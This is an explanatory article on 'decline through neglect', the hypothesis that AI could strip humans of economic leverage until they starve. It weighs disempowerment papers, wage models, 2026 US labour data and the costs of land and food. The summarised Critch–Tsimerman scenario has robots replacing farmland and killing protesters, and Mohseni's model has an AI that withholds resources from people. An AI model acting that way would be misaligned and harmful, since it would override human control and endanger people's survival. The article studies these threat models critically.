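# Could humans lose all economic leverage to AI and decline through neglect rather than violence?

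## What decline through neglect would mean, and who expects it

Decline through neglect is a hypothetical outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In it, most people can no longer earn a living, own little and have no means of pressing for more, and they die out over generations because nobody provides for them. Machines do the work, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines, or to the machines themselves. The farms, clinics and public budgets that keep people alive shrink because nobody with power has a reason to maintain them. This differs from the better-known fear of an AI takeover, in which machines seize control and kill or subdue people.

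The idea is an extreme version of what researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces the people who run them. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, sets out that broader hypothesis. The hypothesis has since reached the general public through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Most versions assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones. Nobody has observed such a decline on a world scale.

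### A chain of five links

The claim is easier to test as a series of events, each of which would have to happen.

1. Human labour loses its market value. Machines do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, so wages fall below subsistence.
2. Property stops supporting people. They sell it to live, or a government expropriates it (takes it without free consent or full payment). Or they keep it while faster-growing fortunes dilute their share and outbid them for land and energy.
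3. States and wealthy owners stop making transfers such as pensions, benefits and charity.
4. Necessities become unobtainable. Food may still exist, but it lies outside what the economist Amartya Sen called a person's entitlement, the goods they can legally get with what they own, earn, trade or receive as gifts.
5. Deaths exceed births for generations.

A person with no wage can survive on either property or transfers, so the chain requires both to fail. If each link had a 50 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent for each link, it would be about 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone can be nearly certain that wages will collapse and still doubt the conclusion. The last link, permanent decline, is also demanding. Populations usually recover even from a famine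 that kills a tenth of them, so permanent decline requires conditions that stay bad or birth rates that stay low.

### Neglect and killing

Neglect means deaths, or births that never happen, because of a failure to provide for people, where nobody sets out to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Their first question about each imagined future in which all or nearly all humans die is whether anyone intended to kill. They follow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so they count a catastrophe as intentional even if somebody meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result.

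Forced removal, blockade and withheld rations are harder to classify as neglect or violence. A government that drives farmers off their land may want only the land, and an army that blockades a city may want only its surrender, but the people who then starve had food, or a way to get it, until someone cut them off by force. Hunger also results from force when a government seizes the fields or hunting grounds people live on and later stops their rations, even if stopping them to save money looks like mere neglect.

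A workable way to tell violence from neglect is to ask whether anyone used force to take food or a livelihood that people already had. Evicting a family from its farmland at gunpoint is violence by this test, but outbidding the family for the land is not. Many deaths in histories of dispossession involved such force, so they are poor evidence of what neglect can do by itself. The test does not separate the two perfectly, because even the purest case of neglect has some force in the background. Somebody has to stop hungry people from walking into a granary or ploughing a field that legally belongs to someone else.

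### What gives people leverage

Economic leverage is the ability to obtain goods or concessions because others need one's labour, property, taxes, military service or cooperation. Work is the most common source, because an employer who needs a worker has to pay enough to keep them. Property gives its owner something to sell or rent out. Taxes make a government's income depend on its people's prosperity, though less so where the state gets its revenue from oil. Military service gives ordinary people leverage over their rulers because a state needs soldiers both to fight its wars and to carry out any violence against its own population.

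Votes bind a government only while officials, courts and armed forces honour the result. It is unclear whether they would keep doing so if they needed nothing else from voters. The ability to revolt backs up the vote by giving people leverage through the damage they can do.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reduces these sources to two, the AI's dependence on people and the costs that people can impose on it, and builds a bargaining model around them. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human help, and γ the loss people could inflict if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of the AI's full output. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, it will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

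x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose people need a tenth of all resources, and the AI could produce 95 per cent of its output without them. Their cooperation is then worth 5 per cent to the AI, so it gains from giving them the tenth they need only if they can also threaten damage worth more than another 5 per cent. As the AI becomes fully independent and the threat becomes trivial, the combined value of cooperation and avoided damage falls to zero, and no such deal remains. The "AI" in the model can also stand for the people who control it, in which case the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else.

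This result has two limits. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that independence rises and the threat shrinks as AI grows more capable. The benchmark is also the standard of living before AI, which for most people is well above bare survival, so people could fall below it and still have enough to eat.

In the model, when several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. So a small group that controls a bottleneck, such as the supply of advanced chips, could keep its leverage long after billions of people had lost theirs.

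### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy and of public decisions. If an economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of income fell from 100 to 5 per cent, a population of unchanged size would still be five times richer on average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or cripple civilisation, includes a future like this, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Many would call that a disaster even though nobody starves.

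In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them is rich. Decline through neglect requires either absolute disempowerment or a collapse in births that has some other cause. Absolute disempowerment does not automatically follow from relative disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the relative kind. People steer the large systems they live in partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. They also have a protection that nobody designed: economies, states and cultures have had to serve people reasonably well because they could not run without them. Firms need workers who are fit enough to work, for example, and governments need people with income to tax. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both protections weaken. Losses in one area then spread to others, because economic power shapes culture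 and politics, which also shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible.

None of this requires AI to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that competition would push humans out even in a society that loved them and wanted to keep them in charge. A hospital that let a human operate when a machine was safer, for example, would look reckless. He also expected pressure on governments, because citizens whose only income was a state allowance would have every reason to campaign full-time for a bigger one, and a state that shut them out would be more stable than one that did not. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said, and he argues that Western states have treated their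 people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

This historical account is incomplete at best, because the same states also came to support many people who would never work again. The central question in the dispute is how much of that support depended on the leverage of workers and voters, and how much on other motives.

One route from relative to absolute disempowerment is competition for basic resources such as land and energy. Duvenaud expects this to come late. At first most people would live better than ever as goods and services became cheap, and this might last a long time. But after enough doublings of the machine economy, some basic resource would run short, and land that fed a family could instead support a great deal of computing. A property tax that rose with the land's value would be enough to push the family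 out without anyone seizing the land, much as such taxes already push some older owners out of houses larger than they need.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why anyone would bother to squeeze out the Earth's inhabitants when the Earth is a tiny part of the resources within reach of a civilisation that can settle space. Duvenaud replied that the answer depends on whether there is a single authority that can make and keep a promise to leave humans their share. Without one, he said, expansion happens piece by piece, and whoever lives next to the last human plot has a strong reason to want it.

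Humans could also decline without any contest over resources if the supply chains that serve them decayed. The costs of running a fertiliser plant or a vaccine factory hardly fall when it loses customers, so the remaining customers pay more, and some plants close. People might then have money but less and less to buy. In a world with capable robots, this route is less convincing than a contest over resources, because the robots could presumably make bread or medicine in small batches at little cost. Decline would follow only if nobody who controlled such robots chose to use them that way.

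Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't have "a slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep even a small rent forever, but he claims they would be very vulnerable. Rob Wiblin's written summary of the interview gives Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100 as 70 to 80 per cent, but "doom" there means the destruction of much of what humanity values, so the figure doesn't estimate how likely people are to starve or die out.

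The United States lost most of its horses and mules because their work lost value once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni cites the case to show what can happen to a partner that is no longer useful. But horses never owned the farms, and their owners decided whether they bred. People start with property, legal rights and control over their own reproduction, so the analogy holds only if they lose most of these first.

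### A scenario in which people starve

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, go further than Kulveit and colleagues and describe how the deaths might occur. They present this scenario as a possibility to avoid. It is one of five in their taxonomy, and the only one in which nobody has the goal of killing humans.

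In the story, language models handle business correspondence by 2026 and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, and some jurisdictions grant them rights. AI systems advise politicians and later hold office. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all the remaining work of economic value. They also become the main consumers, so markets increasingly consist of robots serving robots. Only a tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, as owners of robots in the places that still allow it. Humans also become a minority of the electorate.

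Then farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies dwindle, and in some regions pollution that is harmless to machines reaches levels toxic to humans. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to matter. Some turn to violence, and the machines quickly kill them as pests. Within a few years of farming ending worldwide, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

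In the scenario, humans lose work, votes and food in a plausible order, but it covers property and transfers only briefly. Critch and Tsimerman do not explain how the humans who owned the farmland lost it, or why they spent none of the sale price on food. The robots even pledge their earnings to charity, yet no charity feeds the hungry. The killing of the violent protesters matters more than its brief mention suggests. Most of the deaths in the story are from neglect, but starving people who could still revolt might have taken back some of the farmland, and force removes that possibility. A version without killing would need another reason why desperate people fail to get food.

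Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a mistake. It is a large omission when the question is decline through neglect, because a population whose total fertility rate (the average number of children a woman would bear at current birth rates) stays well below about 2.1 will eventually shrink even if no one dies of hunger.

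### Those who doubt it

Many sceptics accept that human labour may become worthless but dispute what would follow. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, expects people to live on retirement income from what they own, provided that humans and machines share a law that both accept. Others look to taxes and transfers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, for example, Trammell proposes a global, steeply progressive tax on capital to contain the extreme inequality that full automation would bring. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a political objection: the gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, although people who see a threat coming usually organise against it.

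## What economic models and labour data say about wages

Wages could stay above subsistence even if machines could do every job. In economic models of full automation, wages collapse, stagnate or rise, depending mainly on what economists assume will stay scarce once labour is plentiful. In some models where people keep a decent wage, they still lose the bargaining power that used to come with it.

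### How AI workers could lower pay

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that wages will probably fall too low to live on in the long run. The argument uses a standard production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A measures technology. W is land, which here also stands for any other essential input that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land would double output. But land is fixed, and if only labour and capital double, output grows by less than double because each worker and machine has less land to use. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale.

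In a competitive market the wage equals labour's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. An employer who paid more would lose money on the last person hired, and an employer who paid less would lose workers to rivals. The marginal product is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

w = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative. More labour therefore lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. If AGI software and robots can do anything a worker can, each one adds to L as another worker would, and factories can produce them much faster than the human workforce can grow.

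Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 (illustrative values, not Barnett's), and people and AI together supply 1,000 times as much labour as people alone do now. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4) × 1,000^0.3, or about a half. If capital grows only 10-fold, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4) × 10^0.3, or about an eighth.

| | Capital grows 1,000-fold | Capital grows 10-fold |
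|---|---|---|
| Total output | about 500 times higher | about 126 times higher |
| Wage | halves | falls to about an eighth |
| Improvement in technology that would restore the wage | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| Human workers' share of income | from 60% to 0.06% | from 60% to 0.06% |

Wages fall in this example mainly because capital grows slowly. Barnett considers this bottleneck plausible in the short run, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be a huge project. But AI could also help build infrastructure and speed up research, so Barnett thinks wages could just as plausibly keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

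Land scarcity lowers wages more slowly. With these exponents, the wage falls by about 7 per cent each time labour and capital both double, and a 7 per cent improvement in technology offsets the fall.

If wages fell to an eighth of today's level, some workers could still afford enough food. Average hourly pay in the US private sector was $38.00 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). An eighth of that is $4.75, or $38 for an eight-hour day, which buys enough food at current prices. The same fall would put many workers in the poorest countries below subsistence.

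Current prices would not last, however, because in this model the rent on land rises as fast as total output. If capital keeps pace with labour, rents rise about 500-fold while wages halve, so a worker could rent only a thousandth as much land with a day's pay as before. Growing food takes a lot of land, so wages could fall much further measured in food than in goods overall, unless farmers learned to grow food on far less land.

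In an economy that ran on human labour, starvation kept wages from staying below subsistence. If pay fell that low, workers died, labour became scarcer and pay rose again. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this correction, because the supply of labour would no longer shrink when people starved. Wages could then settle at the cost of running an AI, which might be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

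Technology has offset these pressures since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that it can't do so forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, any additional AI workers must share the same land. This reasoning implies that wages will eventually fall, but not when. Barnett also offers forecasts for much shorter periods, described as guesses, which put the chance that wages crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. Barnett explicitly does not predict starvation, since people could live on dividends, government welfare or charity.

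### Comparative advantage and the horse

A common reply is that people would always have something to sell because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or clean 20 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean two rooms. The AI gives up five reports for every room it cleans, and the person gives up only half a report. Both gain if the AI writes and the person cleans at any price between half a report and five reports per room. By cleaning two rooms, the person can earn up to ten reports in the hour it would have taken to write one.

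In the same example, the wage also has an upper limit. The person cleans a tenth as much in an hour as the AI could, so nobody will pay them more than a tenth of the AI's hourly price. If competition among suppliers brings that price down to 50 cents, the person earns at most 5 cents an hour. Many machine-made goods would also be cheap, but food might not be if machines and farms competed for the same land.

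The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that people do better by trading than by not trading, but not that they do better than before AI or can afford to eat. Someone with no land could not survive without trade, so they may still have very little even if trade improves their position. Barnett concludes that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low, because anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay.

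The decline of the horse illustrates the point. The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). Each mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, besides what it grazed. The cropland used to feed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915 and fell to 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the land that tractors freed to grow food and fibre for people.

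*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, describes farms where horses still pulled planters, ploughs and mowers in 1956. About two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days that year. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some light and occasional jobs, but ten days of work could hardly pay for a year of feed.

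The comparison with horses is a poor forecast because people start with property and votes. The herd also did not shrink through neglect alone. By Csorba's figures, slaughterhouses turned about 40 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms from 1948 to 1958 into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Numbers later recovered modestly. A government survey that Olmstead and Rhode cite counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999, with more than 3.2 million on farms, which was more than in 1960. Almost all were kept for recreation. These animals had almost no economic use and survived in large numbers because people liked having them, but only for as long as their owners were willing to pay.

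### Models in which workers keep their pay

Other economists have found conditions under which automation helps workers. In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) concluded that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage. They also showed that it raises the average wage if machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data.

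The working-paper version of Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017) gives the simplest proof that better technology raises total wages. It assumes an economy with one good and one kind of worker, where total wages are whatever remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital. Better technology raises output. Firms can always obtain more capital at the going interest rate, so its owners earn only the normal return on whatever they add. The rest of the gain must go to labour, because labour is the one input that nobody can produce.

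This proof depends on constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a steady interest rate. Caselli and Manning show what happens when each condition fails. If robots needed some rare earth, for example, its owners could take the gains. If new technology pushed up interest rates, the extra return to capital could come out of wages. They compare economies that have finished adjusting to new technology, so their result does not rule out a long fall in pay during the adjustment.

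The result also breaks down in the case most relevant here, where firms can build robots that are identical to people or better, because labour is then no longer scarce. Caselli and Manning say that wages would fall to zero in the long run, but so would all prices, creating an economy of total abundance. They accept that their method is poorly suited to this case. Their theorem is a good reason to doubt that ordinary automation impoverishes workers in general, but it gives no reason to doubt that AGI would.

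*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, assumes AGI and still finds a floor under pay. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. In the model, computers can do any job, but each job uses computing power that could have produced something else. The wage therefore depends on the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If matching a nurse takes $30 of computing an hour, a hospital will pay a nurse up to $30 an hour.

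In Restrepo's model, the price of computing, and the wage with it, settles at a positive level as data centres multiply, because nothing else is scarce and each extra unit of computing keeps adding the same amount of output. If the supply of land were fixed, each unit would add less than the one before.

Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, this move could not raise total output, so the workers must add at least as much to the AI economy as they would produce in the zone. Their pay in the AI economy equals what they add to it, and their pay before AI equals what they would produce in the zone, so their total pay cannot be lower than before. Individual workers can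 still lose, since the argument covers only the total.

The people in this zone would need fields, water and energy. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. A footnote adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." This is true of humanity as a whole but not of a worker who rents a flat, so the reassurance depends on who could live on property income.

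Workers would lose their leverage in a world with AGI even if their wages held up. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. The labour share (the fraction of national income paid for work) would then approach zero. If half of all workers stopped work today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. A general strike would therefore be no threat, even if the strikers were well paid.

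Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows how the effect on wages depends on returns to scale and on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or can replace them completely but still work a little better alongside them. The table gives the effect under each set of assumptions once productive machines are abundant.

| | People still add something to machines' work | Machines are perfect substitutes |
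|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns (land or another input is scarce) | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant returns | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

In a simple model with constant returns, wages can rise even though production doesn't require workers. Suppose output is (√K + √L)², where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Output is K when nobody works, so machines can produce everything alone, but the wage is 1 + √(K/L), which grows with the number of machines. With one machine per worker, the wage is 2 and labour receives half of all income. With 10,000 machines per worker, the wage is 101, but labour's share falls to about 1 per cent.

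Trammell also argues that a person could still earn a high wage for work that a robot could do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Under constant returns, electricity that could do such valuable work would itself be expensive. The popular intuition that nobody would pay a person a decent wage for this work holds only if there are so many robots that each one can add less.

Wages can also fall towards zero without a shortage of land. If engineers improve machines that work alone faster than they improve the tools that people use, investors will put their money into the machines, leaving people with less and less equipment to work with. Replying to Trammell's post, Barnett said that the post's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly those in the Epoch AI essay. Trammell took no position on how likely a fall was, but thought this shift in investment might be a reason to be more pessimistic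 than Barnett.

These results suggest that if wages collapse within 20 years, the cause is more likely to be slow growth in the equipment that makes people productive than land scarcity. Natural resources account for only a small share of income today, so Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from the present one. Over centuries of growth, fixed land and energy matter far more. The favourable theorems are least reliable when AI builds up rapidly before capital has caught up, or when a very large machine economy runs up against finite resources.

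### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers also help to pay for the machines that replace them. Their pensions and bank deposits finance factories and data centres, so automation that cut wages too quickly could run short of money. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when this brake stops working. They call the point "breakaway", and in simplified notation the condition is

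B = S − I ≥ 0,

where S is the saving that comes from the income of physical capital and AI workers, and I is the investment needed to maintain the automated system and keep extending it.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and save a tenth of it, while the owners of capital and AI receive 40 and save half. If automation requires 24 of investment, the owners' savings cover 20, and the other 4 has to come from workers, who save 6. Now suppose more automation shifts income towards the owners, so that they receive 50 and workers receive 48. The owners then save 25, which covers the 24, and automation can continue without workers' savings.

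In this example total output has fallen from 100 to 98, and people still earn nearly half of all income. Edhan and Hellman show that breakaway can happen while firms still need people for many tasks, because it depends on finance. They also show that a shift of income towards owners can bring it closer even if the extra automation makes the economy slightly poorer. For breakaway to last, each further step of automation must add at least as much to the owners' savings as it adds to the cost of continuing.

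AI's effect on workers' income depends on how easily it replaces them. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, adding AI workers lowers total labour income if the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how readily firms swap one input for another) is above 1 divided by capital's share of income, and raises it if the elasticity is below that threshold. If physical capital receives 30 per cent of income, the threshold is about 3.3. So an economy could stop depending on workers' savings while their pay was rising.

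Breakaway would remove a minor source of workers' leverage. Before breakaway, the owners of machines have some interest in the prosperity of workers as a group, although individual savers can't bargain by withholding a pension contribution. The model also suggests that owners may not need wage earners as customers, because owners can spend their income on more machines. However, it classes savings by type of income, so a worker's dividends count as income from capital. An economy could therefore pass breakaway while ordinary people owned much of it.

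### The US labour market in late 2026

Official US figures show no collapse in the demand for workers. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026 and had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 per cent since March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job was 59.3 per cent, barely changed since January. Professional and business services, which include much of the office work that language models can help with, added 70,000 jobs in October and had added 269,000 since a low point a year earlier. But the information industry lost about 33,000 jobs over the three months to October.

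The job market was weaker in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment still fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The job loss is too small to distinguish statistically from zero, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as significant only when it reaches about 122,000.

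Slow hiring over a longer period is harder to dismiss, but it can result from a shortage of workers as well as a shortage of jobs. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, which Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) calls lacklustre compared with earlier years. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. The labour force shrank by a million in a year, and an analyst Rainey quotes thought employers could not hire many more people because most of those who wanted work already had it.

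Pay gives a little more cause for concern. According to Rainey's figures, hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year before. At that rate, real pay would take about a century to halve. Inflation can cause this kind of fall even without AI.

Early effects of AI may appear in entry-level jobs, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 702,000 unemployed people looking for their first job in August, 818,000 in September and 778,000 in October, when they made up about 11 per cent of the unemployed. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6 per cent. These national figures show no obvious break, but they could hide a sharp fall in the hiring of junior programmers, for example, if other industries were taking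 on more beginners.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, which may be creating jobs in some places and removing them in others. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November, but such work could disappear once companies have built their data centres. The figures rule out mass displacement across the US economy by late 2026. They also fit the models in which partial automation raises pay, but those models leave open what full automation would do to it.

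Unemployment would be a poor warning sign. In Barnett's model, everyone who wants work can find it, even when the wage is too low to live on. The labour share would be more informative, because in almost every model of full automation it falls towards zero whether wages rise or fall. But it can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms. Employment and hourly pay do not reveal a fall in the labour share, since both can grow while profits grow faster.

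The number of jobs may also respond very late to automation. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks, and an employer needs a person until machines can do all of them. If a job has ten such tasks and automation reaches them independently, automating 90 per cent of all tasks leaves about 65 per cent of these jobs still needing a person. Automating 99 per cent leaves about 10 per cent. Most of the job losses would come at the end, after years of reassuring employment figures.

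High wages could be misleading for a similar reason. In one version of Restrepo's model, computing is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as they discover how. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where pay can be high because the economy cannot expand without that work. When firms automate the last of those tasks, workers have no others to move into, and their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that can replace them.

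## Whether property could support people who cannot earn

Most people today own too little property to live on if wages fell below subsistence. If the machine economy grew fast enough, even small holdings could provide an adequate income, but people would have to keep their property and its share of the economy while machines competed with them for land and energy.

### How many people own enough

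The poorest half of the world's adults, about 2.8 billion people, hold 2 per cent of the world's wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*. The richest tenth hold three-quarters. The average member of the poorest half owns about €6,500, or $7,550 by the conversion in Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025).

The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimate that a healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 a day in 2025, or about $1,560 a year (World Bank, *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?*, 2026). This is the price of the cheapest local foods that meet dietary guidelines, in purchasing power parity dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Someone with $7,550 who sold everything could eat this way for just under five years. If they kept the capital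 and lived on a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, they would have 83 cents a day.

At that return, paying for the diet indefinitely takes about $39,000. The World Inequality Lab estimates the median wealth of the world's adults at roughly $30,000, so more than half could not cover even their own food. Fortune (2026) reports a compatible finding from the bank UBS's annual wealth survey, that just over 41 per cent of adults hold less than $10,000, down from nearly 75 per cent in 2000. In the United States the median adult has $68,998, which at 4 per cent would yield about $7.50 a day. That pays for food and little else, and much of the typical American's wealth is the house they live in.

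Full automation would change this calculation because nearly all income would go to owners. World income is about €115 trillion ($133 trillion) a year, based on the World Inequality Lab's figures of nearly €14,000 per person and 8.2 billion people. If the poorest half received 2 per cent of that as owners, each adult in that half would get about $950 a year, too little for a healthy diet. If output grew tenfold and their share stayed the same, each would get about $9,500, six times the cost of that diet.

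That average includes people who own nothing and would still receive nothing. It also assumes the property of the poor earns as much as everyone else's, but a hut or a few goats would gain little from a boom in computing. Public schemes to spread capital could close some of this gap, though Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that their designers disagree about how much control citizens should have over that capital.

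### What it would cost to keep everyone alive

The world as a whole could afford to feed everyone. The table compares three standards of support with world income. The lowest is the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, and about 10 per cent of people live below it, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. The highest is twice the cost of a healthy diet, to cover shelter, medicine and other needs as well. The table's percentages are approximate because the costs and incomes are in different kinds of dollars.

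| Standard of support for 8.2 billion people | Cost per year | Share of world income now | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty line, $3 a day | $9.0 trillion | 7% | 0.7% |
| Healthy diet, $4.28 a day | $12.8 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| Healthy diet plus the same again | $25.6 trillion | 19% | 2% |

These are the costs of supporting everyone as if they had no income. Topping up the incomes of people who fall short would cost much less. Yet about 2.7 billion people could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, so a world that can easily pay for something may still not provide it. Most of those people survive on cheaper, less healthy food, so survival costs less than a healthy diet.

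If the economy were ten times larger and food still cost about what it does today, nobody could plausibly claim that feeding people was too expensive. But competition for land could make food cost much more.

### When solar panels compete with crops

Suppose one person's food takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, about the world's cropland per person. Suppose also that solar panels on that land produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, counting nights and cloudy days, and that electricity sells for $30 a megawatt-hour. These are round numbers for illustration.

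2,000 m² × 10 W/m² × 8,760 hours = about 175 megawatt-hours a year

175 megawatt-hours × $30 = about $5,300 a year

The electricity would sell for $5,300, more than three times the price of the diet, but much of that revenue would go to panels, wiring and maintenance. If those cost $25 per megawatt-hour, a solar company could offer no more than $5 per megawatt-hour for the land, or about $880 a year for the plot. Farmers would have to match that offer to keep growing food, and would pass the cost on. The diet would then cost up to $2,440 a year, or $6.70 a day.

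Suppose the panels were free, so that the land earned the whole $5,300. The diet would then cost about $6,800 a year. Feeding everyone would take about 42 per cent of today's world income, but only 4 per cent of an economy ten times larger. Even on these extreme assumptions, humanity could afford to eat if its income grew with the economy. Anyone who owned enough land to grow their own diet would have some protection, because the rent they could charge would rise as fast as their food bill. People with no land and a fixed income would struggle to afford food.

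Solar panels are unlikely to displace crops soon. Covering all the world's cropland with them would generate about 1.4 million terawatt-hours a year, more than 40 times the electricity the world generates now. Unless demand grew to match, the price of electricity would collapse and the panels would not earn back their cost. Builders also have better places to start, such as the Sahara, which covers more than half as much ground as all the world's cropland, gets more sun and grows almost nothing. Electricity is expensive to send across an ocean, but companies can build data centres in the desert and send the results out by data cable.

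Food production may also stop needing farmland. Microbes that feed on hydrogen can already make edible protein. A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 1.1 megawatt-hours of energy a year, so if factories could turn electricity into a full diet with 10 per cent efficiency, each person would need about 11 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. That electricity would cost about $320 at $30 a megawatt-hour, and about 120 square metres of solar panels could supply it. Farming the same calories takes 2,000 square metres because plants store little of the sunlight that falls on them.

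If demand for energy has no limit, these defences only delay the problem. Electricity use would take about 130 years to grow 45-fold at 3 per cent a year, but only about 15 years at 30 per cent. Once the deserts were full, the value of land and energy could keep rising with the size of the economy. If the rent on a plot rose in proportion to output, growth would never reduce food's share of world spending. Factory-made food would still help because it needs much less land, but people would have to outbid machines for the electricity.

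Cheap machine-made goods do not necessarily make land expensive, as Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows with a model of an economy that has one fixed resource. In simplified notation, the total rent on that resource is

R = k(M − E),

where M is the economy's stock of other resources, E is the part of them that goes into making automated goods, and k measures how much people want land compared with the things that automation does not produce.

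Suppose k is 1, M is 100 and E is 60, so rent is 40. If automation halves the cost of goods and people buy the same amount, E falls to 30 and rent rises to 70, because people spend some of what they save on bidding for land. If they buy three times as much, E rises to 90 and rent falls to 10. So rents rise only when purchases of machine-made goods grow proportionally less than the goods get cheaper. However, the model leaves out competition for land between solar panels and crops, because it treats automated goods as taking no land to make. When goods need land or energy, higher demand for them can push rents up.

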